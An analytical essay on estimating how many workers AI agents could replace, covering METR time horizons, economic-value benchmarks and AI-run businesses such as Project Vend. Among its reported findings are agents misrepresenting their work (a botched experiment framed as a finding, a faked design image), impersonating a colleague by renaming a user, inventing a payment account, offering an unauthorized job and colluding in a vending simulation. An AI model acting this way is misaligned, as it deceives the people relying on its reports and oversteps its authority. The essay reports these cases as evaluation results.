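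Models are improving at this kind of work as well. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas all the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But METR has too few such tasks to estimate a doubling time. This is a serious gap for measuring AI against organizations, because a firm also has to decide which products to build and which projects to abandon, and it may not learn for years whether those decisions were right.

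Even among tasks that a computer can score, horizons vary widely by field. In follow-up work, METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use, in which an agent operates a computer by looking at its screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. A model that can do five-hour programming tasks would therefore have a horizon of only three to seven and a half minutes on visual tasks. These ratios date from 2025, so newer models may be less uneven.

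Such differences limit what a headcount can mean. A small firm's programmer may also have to update the accounts in a web browser, and an agent that can do only the programming hasn't replaced that person. In Imas and colleagues' model, the agent's competence at the combined job would be close to its competence at the task it does worse.

METR also acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and has goals that nobody has fully specified. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original study, and they also did worse when graders judged the whole result. Since METR times people who are new to each project, an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

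Training may widen the gap between how models perform on tests and how they perform on real work. AI companies can use reinforcement learning on almost any task that can be scored automatically, so models get a lot of practice on tasks resembling METR's. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies use for training, which is hard for a small nonprofit.

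Data from inside AI companies suggest the gap is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own research work with extrapolations of METR's chart for the same models. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

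Those ratios probably exaggerate the models' weakness. Naam's comparison uses horizons inferred from a separate index of AI capability, not measured by METR. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to requests that nobody could fulfill. Suppose 15% of the tasks that employees assign are impossible as written. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent would need to complete 94% of the possible ones. On GPT-5's curve, that would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5, with no change in the model's ability. Still, real jobs include impossible requests, and a good employee would notice them and ask what the boss wanted.

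### METR's replies to misreadings

Nine months after the original paper, one of its main authors wrote an article for METR responding to common misreadings, including the idea that a time horizon is how long an AI can run by itself. The error bars are so wide that a 10% or 20% gap between two models means little. But the method can establish how fast horizons are growing, because they have increased by several orders of magnitude.

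The author also warned that people may not be able to delegate every task shorter than the horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when errors do serious damage and are hard to detect. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation. If an agent needs help half as often but its problems are more complicated, each one will take longer to fix. Whether a firm can do without an employee depends on the work that people still have to do, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

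METR could report the horizon for 99% success, but it would need about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### Does AI fail at a constant rate?

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler explanation of why agents fail at long tasks. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake during each minute's worth of human work. Its chance of success then falls by half over every further stretch of a fixed length, as a radioactive substance decays:

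p(t) = (1/2)^(t/T),

where *T* is the 50% horizon. A task twice as long as the horizon has a 25% chance of success, and one four times as long has a chance of (1/2)^4, or about 6%.

This is appealing because it explains failure by a mechanism instead of just fitting a curve. It also makes predictions that differ from METR's curve. Using GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the two compare as follows:

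| Human time for the task | Success on METR's curve | Success at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes (4*T*) | 24% | 6% |
| 40 hours | 9% | Below 0.001% |

GPT-5 doesn't fit the constant-rate model well. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, or 0.32 times the 50% horizon, but METR's figure is 25 minutes. GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks than the model predicts, and its fitted success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. This comparison is limited evidence against the model because the 80% figure comes from METR's fitted curve, which assumes a particular shape.

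The results for individual tasks are stronger evidence. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every task of about two hours, it would get the same result in all six attempts on only about 3% of them. In METR's data, it got the same result every time on about two-thirds. A single failure rate is also hard to reconcile with Fithian's finding that tasks ranging from two minutes to half an hour were about equally hard for AI. At a single failure rate, a model with a one-hour horizon should succeed on 98% of two-minute tasks but only 71% of half-hour ones.

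A modified version of Ord's idea could still be correct. Perhaps the failure rate is constant within each task but varies greatly between tasks. If the rates follow an exponential distribution, with many low rates and a few high ones, the average chance of success is exactly

p(t) = 1 / (1 + t/h).

This is METR's curve with *b* equal to 1, fairly close to GPT-5's 0.82. On this view, length is only part of what makes a task hard. An agent may complete one forty-hour job almost every time and another almost never, and knowing which jobs it can do would be more useful to an employer than knowing its average success rate.

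### Do long jobs divide into short ones?

METR leaves out jobs that people could trivially split into independent parts, such as the 1,000 maths problems described earlier. A 27-hour horizon is therefore meant to show that an AI can handle 27 hours of connected work. But few organizations exist to do a single connected job, so we need to know how much larger a project can become before it needs an ability that the agents lack.

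Longer jobs may be easier to divide. Cotra points out that debugging one failing test, a typical one-hour task, is very hard to divide among people, since each step depends on what the previous one revealed. A simple browser game might take one person eight hours. Its parts are easier to identify, but they affect one another so much that it is probably still fastest for one person to write it all. A month-long software project is easier to divide because a design document can describe how the parts fit together, and separate people can then work on, say, the checkout page and the inventory system.

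People nearly always divide projects that take several person-years. Cotra suspects that most large software projects are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". A possible exception is a mathematician's work on a single conjecture, which can involve a year of struggle before a breakthrough.

If this is right, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to sustain a project of any size. Some agents would spend their two weeks dividing up the current goal, others would each complete a part, and all of them would keep records for the agents that came next. No agent would have to understand the entire project or remember its whole history. Going from AI that can do two weeks of one person's work to AI that can do the work of a thousand-person organization would then be a much smaller step than it looks.

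Cotra thinks splitting a long project into pieces for agents probably won't work completely. People on large projects benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that they never fully write down. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that workers could manage without that sense might take two months, far longer than the agents' 80 hours. But agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more documentation and tracking than any human team would tolerate. Some agents had already built software that would take a person weeks or months, such as a C compiler, from very precise specifications.

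The argument depends heavily on the word "consistently". Suppose a project has four parts, each with a 50% chance of success, and all four have to work. The chance of completing the project is about 6%. Ord's formula gives the same chance for one agent doing the whole project, so dividing the work does not by itself improve the odds.

The gain comes from checking each part. If a test detects each failure and another agent gets one independent attempt, the chance of completing each part rises to 75% and the chance of completing the project to 32%. With three attempts per part, the project's chance rises to 59%.

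GPT-5's failures clustered on the same tasks. It failed all six attempts at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and a seventh would probably not have helped. A project with forty such parts would almost certainly contain several that GPT-5 could not finish, however many copies were running. The organization would have to divide those parts again, find another approach or ask a person. How much a time horizon differs from a headcount therefore depends largely on how well agents can recognize a bad plan. That skill is closer to what the judgment tasks in METR's November update require than to what its programming tasks require.

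Every task in METR's suite is self-contained, whereas most human work lasting months involves collaboration. In its article on misreadings, METR asks what a three-year horizon would mean. Such a horizon could describe an AI that replaces a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one that needs no feedback at all. The suite can't distinguish between the two because none of its tasks include repeated contact with a person.

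### Measuring jobs by team time

Cunningham is the colleague mentioned earlier who proposed measuring difficulty by team time instead of solo time. METR's earlier tasks took up to about twenty hours, so its results would have looked much the same in either unit, but the two measures differ for jobs large enough to divide among several people.

This leads to a prediction. If AI progress is steady in team time, horizons in solo time should start to grow faster than exponentially, because each further hour of team time corresponds to more and more solo work. As an illustration, suppose that no job, however large, needs more than 200 hours of team time, and that solo time *s* is related to team time *m* by

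s = m / (1 − m/200).

For short jobs, *s* and *m* are nearly equal. If the AI's horizon in team time doubles every 3.6 months, the results are:

| Months | Horizon in team time | Horizon in solo time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 hours | 13 hours |
| 3.6 | 25 hours | 29 hours |
| 7.2 | 50 hours | 67 hours |
| 10.8 | 100 hours | 200 hours |
| 14.4 | 200 hours | No limit |

The solo horizon more than doubles at each step, then triples, and finally has no upper limit. The 200-hour maximum is invented, and real projects may have no maximum. Building a large factory, for example, takes years even with thousands of workers. But the table shows how a measure could jump even if the pace of AI progress stayed the same.

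Cotra wrote in March 2026 that this acceleration should begin "about now" if the conjecture was correct. METR's November figures show growth of about tenfold a year, the same rate *METR Time Horizons* had calculated in January, so the acceleration isn't visible in them. That is only weak evidence against the conjecture. In the table, the solo horizon grows from 13 to 29 hours in the first 3.6 months, a doubling time of about 3.3 months instead of 3.6. A change that small would be easy to miss when most of the human times are estimates. METR also excludes jobs that split trivially, which removes some of the jobs on which solo and team time would differ most.

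Measuring a horizon in team time still wouldn't give a headcount. Suppose a job takes one person 2,000 hours, while a team of 25 can finish it in 100 hours. The team uses 2,500 person-hours, including 500 extra hours because its members have to work together. If 25 is the smallest team that can meet a 100-hour deadline, an AI that delivers the same result by then has a headcount equivalent of 25. Finding that number requires knowing how the job's duration changes with team size, because neither the solo time nor the team time is enough to determine it.

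## Evaluations built from paid work

Time horizons measure AI in hours of skilled work, whether or not anyone would pay for the result. Several groups now build tests from paid work, here called *economic-value evaluations*, and score AI by whether its work is accepted, by experts' preferences or by money earned. These tests seem a natural basis for estimating headcount, because organizations hire people to do this kind of work.

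An evaluation can value paid work by the price a client paid, by the wages for the hours a professional would need, or only by whether the buyer accepts the result. These measures can give different values for the same job. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a logo that takes ten hours. A company whose staff designer costs $40 an hour would value those hours at $400, and a client who hates the logo would value it at nothing.

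### What a job's price measures

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, released in February 2025, scores models by the actual prices of freelance software jobs. A model "earns" the price of each job it gets right. The benchmark has more than 1,400 jobs from Upwork, worth $1 million in total and ranging from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. For the programming jobs, engineers wrote tests that operate the finished software as a user would. In the other jobs, the model acts as a manager choosing among several freelancers' proposals, and it succeeds if it makes the same choice as the real manager.

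The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about $400,000. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completed about 80% of the programming jobs.

OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, according to METR's article on misreadings. If price measured difficulty, models should do worse on more expensive jobs. The article's author expects price to be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours and doesn't know why the correlation is missing. One possible explanation is that prices reflect urgency. A client may pay more to fix a bug that is driving customers away, even if the repair is simple.

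Earnings still measure value, since clients paid those sums. But a model that doubles its earnings hasn't necessarily moved from junior to senior work. If success is unrelated to price, a model that completes 40% of the jobs will earn about 40% of the money on average, so the dollar figure adds no information about how difficult the completed jobs were. The figure is also noisier than the completion rate, because one $32,000 job counts as much as 640 jobs at $50.

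### Office deliverables and freelance projects

Most office work isn't priced by the task, so OpenAI built GDPval, released in September 2025, from the work of employees. OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP) and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work digitally. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a customer's quote from a price spreadsheet.

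GDPval's tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) assumes a wage of $75 an hour in estimating what GDPval cost to build. At that wage, each task takes about $525 of labor. Experts grade the AI's work by comparing it with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and either choose one or declare a tie.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, won or tied 13.7% of its comparisons with professionals' work, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results, winning or tying just under half. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), which compares three such tests, reports that the top score had reached 74% by February 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro earned that score by winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%, so experts preferred its work more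 than twice as often as the professional's. Much stronger models have come out since, so 74% is best read as a minimum for what AI can do on these tasks today.

Some of those wins may come from appearance. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did better on PDFs and slides than on plain text, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that neat formatting swayed the graders. Hindsight also helps, because about 5% of the tasks concern a period that was in the future when the task was written but has since passed, such as an analysis of the energy market in early 2025, and the AI can search the web for what happened.

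The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built their Remote Labor Index (RLI), released in October 2025, from completed freelance projects instead. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they gathered 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept 240 after checking them for completeness and quality. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost the client about $600, though half took 11.5 hours or less. One client wanted a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different stone. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and supplied only the voiceover.

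An evaluator compares the AI's files with the freelancer's and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Three evaluators vote on each project, and their rate of agreement is 94.4%. High agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails, so even two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

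The best agent at launch had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported 16.1% for July 2026; the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives that figure as 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. The newest scores on Scale Labs' leaderboards are 21.25% (51 projects) for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.83% (50) for GPT-6 Astra and 17.92% (43) for Claude Fable 5.1.

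Better models account for only part of the rise. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed, according to Brand and Burnham. By July, the testers were giving agents up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor and more than 30 professional applications. They had also added a second agent, which reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision, so the July score measures two agents working together.

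The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950 in computing, more than the $600 that clients paid a person on average. Actual spending was presumably lower, because the testers set the limit high enough that few projects would reach it.

### Why the scores differ

In February 2026, AI won or tied on 74% of office deliverables but completed only about 4% of freelance projects. An obvious explanation is that AI can produce a self-contained document but can't complete a job that takes many steps. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train AI, runs two tests that come closer to isolating this difference.

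APEX-1 gives a model tasks from investment banking, consulting, law and medicine, and the model answers each one once, in text. The first version had 200 tasks, and GPT-5 scored highest, at 64%. APEX-Agents has 480 longer tasks, which take an expert about two hours each, from the same fields except medicine. An agent might have to value the payments a company would make to shareholders if the company became a property trust. The file system it uses also contains duplicates, half-finished work and documents about other companies. In both tests, an AI checks the result against criteria that experts wrote.

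The top score on APEX-Agents was 30% in February. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now shows 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, almost the same as the 75.6% that Muse Spark 1.2 scored on APEX-1.

| Evaluation | Earlier top score | Latest top score found |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | About 48% (September 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-1 | 64% (2025) | 75.6% (late 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 30% (February 2026) | 75.5% (late 2026) |
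| RLI | 2.5% (October 2025) | 21.25% (late 2026) |

Mercor has revised the APEX-Agents tasks, so its two scores may not be strictly comparable. Even so, the gap between single answers and multi-step professional work appears to have closed in less than a year. The gap between office work and RLI's freelance projects has narrowed but is still large.

Length doesn't seem to explain what remains. On RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer, whereas METR assumes in its method that success falls. Current models fail at some tasks that are quick for a skilled person, such as writing down the notes of a music recording, but finish some digital art and code in minutes that would take a person hours.

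The medium probably matters more. RLI's testers chose projects whose results an evaluator could look at or listen to, which favored 3D models, video and design. AI is weaker at these than at text. In the first round of tests, 45.6% of failed projects were of amateur quality, and 35.7% were incomplete. The agents are at a further disadvantage because they work on Linux, where Photoshop doesn't run, and have to use free alternatives.

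Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* offers another explanation, that GDPval's instructions are detailed while freelance clients leave a lot unsaid. Brand and Burnham's comparison gives this less support, because they found that RLI's packages, like GDPval's, include all the information needed and little else, and that APEX-Agents is the messier environment. Nobody has yet tested the same models on long, many-sided projects made entirely of text, so it isn't clear from RLI's low scores whether AI struggles with whole projects or mostly with pictures.

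The graders differ as well. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for RLI and calibrated it on older models. It was too lenient on newer ones, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human evaluators accepted 6.25%. The judge had trouble operating the software needed to inspect the files, as AI workers do. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. An evaluator has to open the model to notice the mismatch. Mercor's AI grader checks specific facts, which is easier, so its scores may be less inflated, but a human client might still judge the work more harshly.

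### From acceptance rate to headcount

None of these percentages is a number of people. The following example, with invented numbers, converts one into a headcount.

An office produces 1,000 deliverables a month. Each takes a professional one seven-hour working day. With 20 working days in the month, one person can make 20 deliverables, so the office needs 50 people. It now gives every job to an AI, and 60% of the results are good enough to send to clients.

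The simplest calculation is that 600 accepted deliverables equal the output of 30 people. But the 400 bad ones don't come with labels. Someone has to review all 1,000 and redo the failures. If *h* is the time a person needs for a deliverable, *a* the acceptance rate and *r* the time to review one, and if redoing a failure takes as long as starting afresh, the time saved per deliverable is

h − r − (1 − a)h = ah − r.

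Here that is 4.2 hours minus the review time. With one hour of review, the AI saves 3,200 hours a month. Each person works 140 hours, so it replaces about 23 people.

| Review time per deliverable | Hours saved per month | People replaced | People still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,200 | 30 | 20 |
| 30 minutes | 3,700 | 26 | 24 |
| 1 hour | 3,200 | 23 | 27 |
| 2 hours | 2,200 | 16 | 34 |
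| 4 hours 12 minutes | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 hours | −800 | −6 | 56 |

With the acceptance rate fixed at 60%, the office could free as many as thirty people or need additional staff. Cutting review time from two hours to one frees seven people, while raising the acceptance rate from 60% to 70% frees five. Benchmarks report the acceptance rate, but an office manager would need to know the review time just as much.

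The consequences of failures matter too. With an hour's review, the AI replaces 33 people instead of 23 if rejected drafts are good enough to halve the work of redoing them. If reviewers miss one bad deliverable in ten, 40 a month reach clients. Having another AI do the reviewing would save time but may be unreliable. In RLI, human evaluators would have rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the automated judge passed.

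The formula also shows that a low score on long jobs can justify a longer review than a high score on short ones. GDPval's break-even review time is 5.2 hours, based on a score of 74% on seven-hour tasks. RLI has a lower score, 21.25%, but its projects average 28.9 hours, so its break-even time is 6.1 hours if success is unrelated to length. For an RLI project of median length, the break-even time is only 2.4 hours.

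Real review times are hard to get. METR's article points out that turning a time horizon into a speedup requires knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking output, which would require screen recordings or logs from coding tools. An evaluator's time on a benchmark is a poor substitute because GDPval's graders and RLI's evaluators have a professional's finished version to compare with the AI's, which an office using AI for the work wouldn't have.

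Even if 23 people were the correct answer, the work would be a batch of separate jobs, like the routine customer emails, that would take a team one day.

### Testing AI on one's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has proposed sacrificing some rigor for realism. It argued in a February article that benchmark tasks tend to be clean, with definite answers, because testers need to run them quickly and often. AI had reached parity with professionals on GDPval, yet its economic effects remained muted. Slow adoption by firms could also explain this gap, so it isn't decisive evidence against GDPval. People can easily try the proposal by picking a few tasks they regularly do at work, letting an AI attempt them, recording where it fails, and repeating the exercise as models improve.

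The article's author spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each of three tasks. Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model with more than forty settings, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article. After two rounds of feedback totaling about forty comments, it still had so many small errors that the author would rather have started again. The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which is dull and takes about two hours. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text to one site but then made up the footnotes.

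The author gave AI a 10% chance of doing the web page by the end of 2026, 5% for the article and 10% for the copying. The dates by which the author gave AI a 50% chance ranged from late 2027 to early 2029.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October, with six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This time the staff graded the results against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

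Hong and colleagues still count a 65% result as a failed task, because a manager would have rejected or revised it. The missing 35% can also be the hard part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about those models. A reader who saw only the write-up might have believed it, and errors like this make review slow.

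*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for an employee in a later round with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

These results come from one small organization whose staff chose the tasks and judged the answers. The February author deliberately picked tasks that AI would find difficult, and a more experienced user might have got better results from the same models. Dropping solved tasks also biases the test over time. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If solved tasks keep leaving the test, models will keep failing it even as they do more of the work. An organization that tracks its own automation should keep solved tasks on the list and count them.

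### Who chose the work and answered for it

In all of these evaluations, a person decides that the work is worth doing, sets its limits and gathers the files before the AI sees the task. In GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents, the AI then gets one set of instructions and returns one set of results, and it cannot ask the client what they meant. Models do have some ability to ask such questions, and the best agent scores about 80% on a separate Scale Labs test of whether agents notice missing information and ask about it. RLI also excludes projects that involve dealing with clients directly and those whose success takes a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking.

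SWE-Lancer's management tasks come closest to testing judgment about other people's work, but the manager only chooses among proposals that freelancers have already written. None of the four evaluations requires dividing a large job among workers or putting the parts back together, so they would all miss most of what a coordinator contributes in the model by Imas and colleagues.

RLI contains about 6,900 hours of work, or three and a half years for one person. An AI that passed all 240 projects would have matched that output without finding clients, turning down bad jobs or choosing which deadline to put first. It would also have had nothing to lose. The freelancers behind RLI had each worked at least 2,000 hours and earned at least $23,000 on Upwork, and delivering a faked bathroom picture could have forced them to refund the client and ruined their reputation. When GPT-5.5 delivered one,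 the evaluators only marked the project as a failure.

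## Businesses and workplaces run by AI agents

Several groups have put AI agents in charge of businesses, simulated and real, or given them a job inside a simulated company. These tests come closer to an organization's work than single freelance projects do, though the businesses have been tiny so far. A freelance project ends once the client accepts or rejects the files, but in a business, earlier decisions limit later ones. For example, a shop that spends its cash on stock nobody wants may be unable to pay its next supplier.

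### A simulated software company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software start-up in which an AI agent works as an employee. The agent has a browser, a code editor and a command line, and it can use the company's internal sites for code, shared files, project tracking and chat. Other AI models play its colleagues, each with a name, role and responsibilities. In one task, the agent has to work out that a colleague's request exceeds the budget and then persuade the colleague to ask for less.

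Twenty students, engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours building the 175 tasks. Each task has several checkpoints, which are worth points. If an agent earns a fraction *f* of the points, its score is

0.5*f* + 0.5*c*,

where *c* is 1 if it passes every checkpoint and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that earns 80% of the points therefore scores only 40%.

The best model in the published results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. Under the scoring formula, this means it earned about 48% of the points on average, but only about a quarter of the points on tasks it didn't complete.

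Agents did better at programming than at administrative and financial work, which most people would find easier. One agent asked a colleague whom to introduce itself to next, got a name, and stopped without contacting that person. Another couldn't find the right person on the chat system, so it renamed a different user to that person's name.

Newer models do better, but how much better depends on their tools. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 174 of the tasks through five tool interfaces. The model completed between 24% and 48% of them, at about 60 cents a task, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had cost more than $4 a task. The completion rates aren't strictly comparable, because the newer study used a different model to play the colleagues. Stronger models than GPT-5.5 have since come out.

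Neither figure can be converted into a number of employees. Xu and colleagues didn't have the resources to test human professionals on the tasks, so nobody knows how long a person would take or how often they would fail. Partial credit can also make an agent look more useful than it is. In *ClawMark* (2026), which tests agents as office coworkers over several working days, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest weighted score, 75.8, but got only 14% of the tasks entirely right.

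### Running a simulated vending machine

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI behaves when it runs a business. Their first test, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent searches the web for products, emails wholesalers and decides on prices. A second agent stocks the machine and collects the cash, standing in for a human helper. An AI model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determines sales from the price, the weather, the day of the week and the variety of products.

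A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. No single decision is difficult, but the agent has to keep making sensible ones for months of simulated time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the first results, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs. Its worst run ended at $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. In the shortest run, it wrongly assumed that an order had arrived, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. It then tried to contact the FBI because its account was still being charged the $2 fee.

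Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the agents' failures and the point at which their memory filled up. That memory held only the most recent 30,000 tokens (fragments of words) of their history, though the agents could also keep notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long summaries every day but never reread any of them.

The human baseline is limited to one person, who tried the task for five hours without preparation and finished with $844. OpenAI's o3-mini finished with a higher average, $907, but only because its runs covered more days. The person gained $344 in 67 simulated days, or $5.14 a day. On average, o3-mini kept selling until day 86, so it gained at most about $4.73 a day.

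Vending-Bench 2 lasts one simulated year. The benchmark adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and it scores the agent only on its final bank balance, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent must also pay $100 per million tokens for the text it generates, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a test that Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August. That is about 18% of the estimate. It was competing with two other models on the same street, so it might have earned a different amount alone. The $63,000 is also a calculation, and no person has earned that sum in the simulation.

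*AutoVend* (2026) compares AI agents with a simple program that follows fixed inventory rules, instead of with a person. Each agent manages a network of vending machines that share a warehouse, and it pays for every restocking visit. Four of the five agents did worse than the program. An agent could therefore beat an unprepared person and still do worse than software that companies could already use. A fair headcount would compare AI with people who have such software, since a real vending company's staff wouldn't do the calculations by hand.

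At the pace of the person who covered 67 days in five hours, a simulated year would take about 27 hours, less than one working week. Vending-Bench 2 involves more negotiation, so it would probably take longer. Still, running one machine is a small part of one person's job. The test is unusual for its number of steps. Slides from a talk by Petersson, which AI Engineer (2026) published, list 2,000 turns for Vending-Bench 2 and 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks they include.

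### A real shop in an office

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The first report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers about a month. An agent nicknamed Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, decided what to stock, when to reorder, what to charge and how to answer customers' messages. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shop for an hourly fee and posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

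The shop lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced the end of discount codes, then brought them back within days.

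The second phase went better. A follow-up report that December, also part of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes the switch to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic also gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could now collect payment before ordering, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic counts that requirement among the most effective changes. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London.

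Sales were still small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales of more than $14,000 for seven machines in various companies' offices, or about $2,000 per machine before subtracting the cost of the goods.

#### The managing agent

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It refused more than a hundred requests for leniency and approved about eight times as many.

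Cash, the shop's chief executive, and Claudius sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". In one business message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and miscalculated the shortfall by about $64. Anthropic suspects the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash. The two agents ran on the same model and so had many of the same blind spots, like the copies in Imas and colleagues' example.

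A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful than the supervising agent. Anthropic thinks this was partly because the merchandise agent had a clearly separate job, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

The agents kept making some errors through both phases, especially believing and trying to please whoever wrote to them. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, a type of contract US law has banned since 1958. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. An employee also convinced Claudius that many colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius then announced that a member of staff had won the post.

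Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* later took over as the shop's customers. *Will AI Replace Traditional Vending* quotes Futurism's account, in which the shop made everything free and went bankrupt after ordering a PlayStation 5 and live fish.

### Whether the tools or the model are to blame

After the first phase, Anthropic argued that many of the mistakes came from poor tools and instructions, and that better ones would fix them. The second phase's results are consistent with this, but the model, the tools and the instructions all changed, so the results don't show which was responsible. The customers' behavior also changed, as employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts.

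The results for GPT-5.5 on TheAgentCompany are better evidence, because its completion rate doubled with a better interface while the model and the tasks stayed the same. A low score from an agent with awkward tools may therefore be a poor measure of the model's ability. But a notebook didn't help Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the vending simulation, because the model never read its notes.

It makes sense to judge the model and its tools together when estimating a headcount equivalent, since companies give their employees tools too, and nobody would measure an accountant's output without a spreadsheet. But someone at Anthropic or Andon Labs had to notice that Claudius was quoting prices without checking them, then write an instruction to prevent it. If people have to add a rule for each new kind of mistake, their hours should count as human labor in the comparison.

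### Shops and a café in 2026

Andon Labs has since moved to larger businesses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden where agents make the business decisions. A lead agent acts as chief executive, and other agents handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. The café also passed an inspection by Sweden's labor authorities.

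In the San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. If a similar shop without AI would need the same two workers and a manager, Luna has replaced at most the manager and perhaps some office work.

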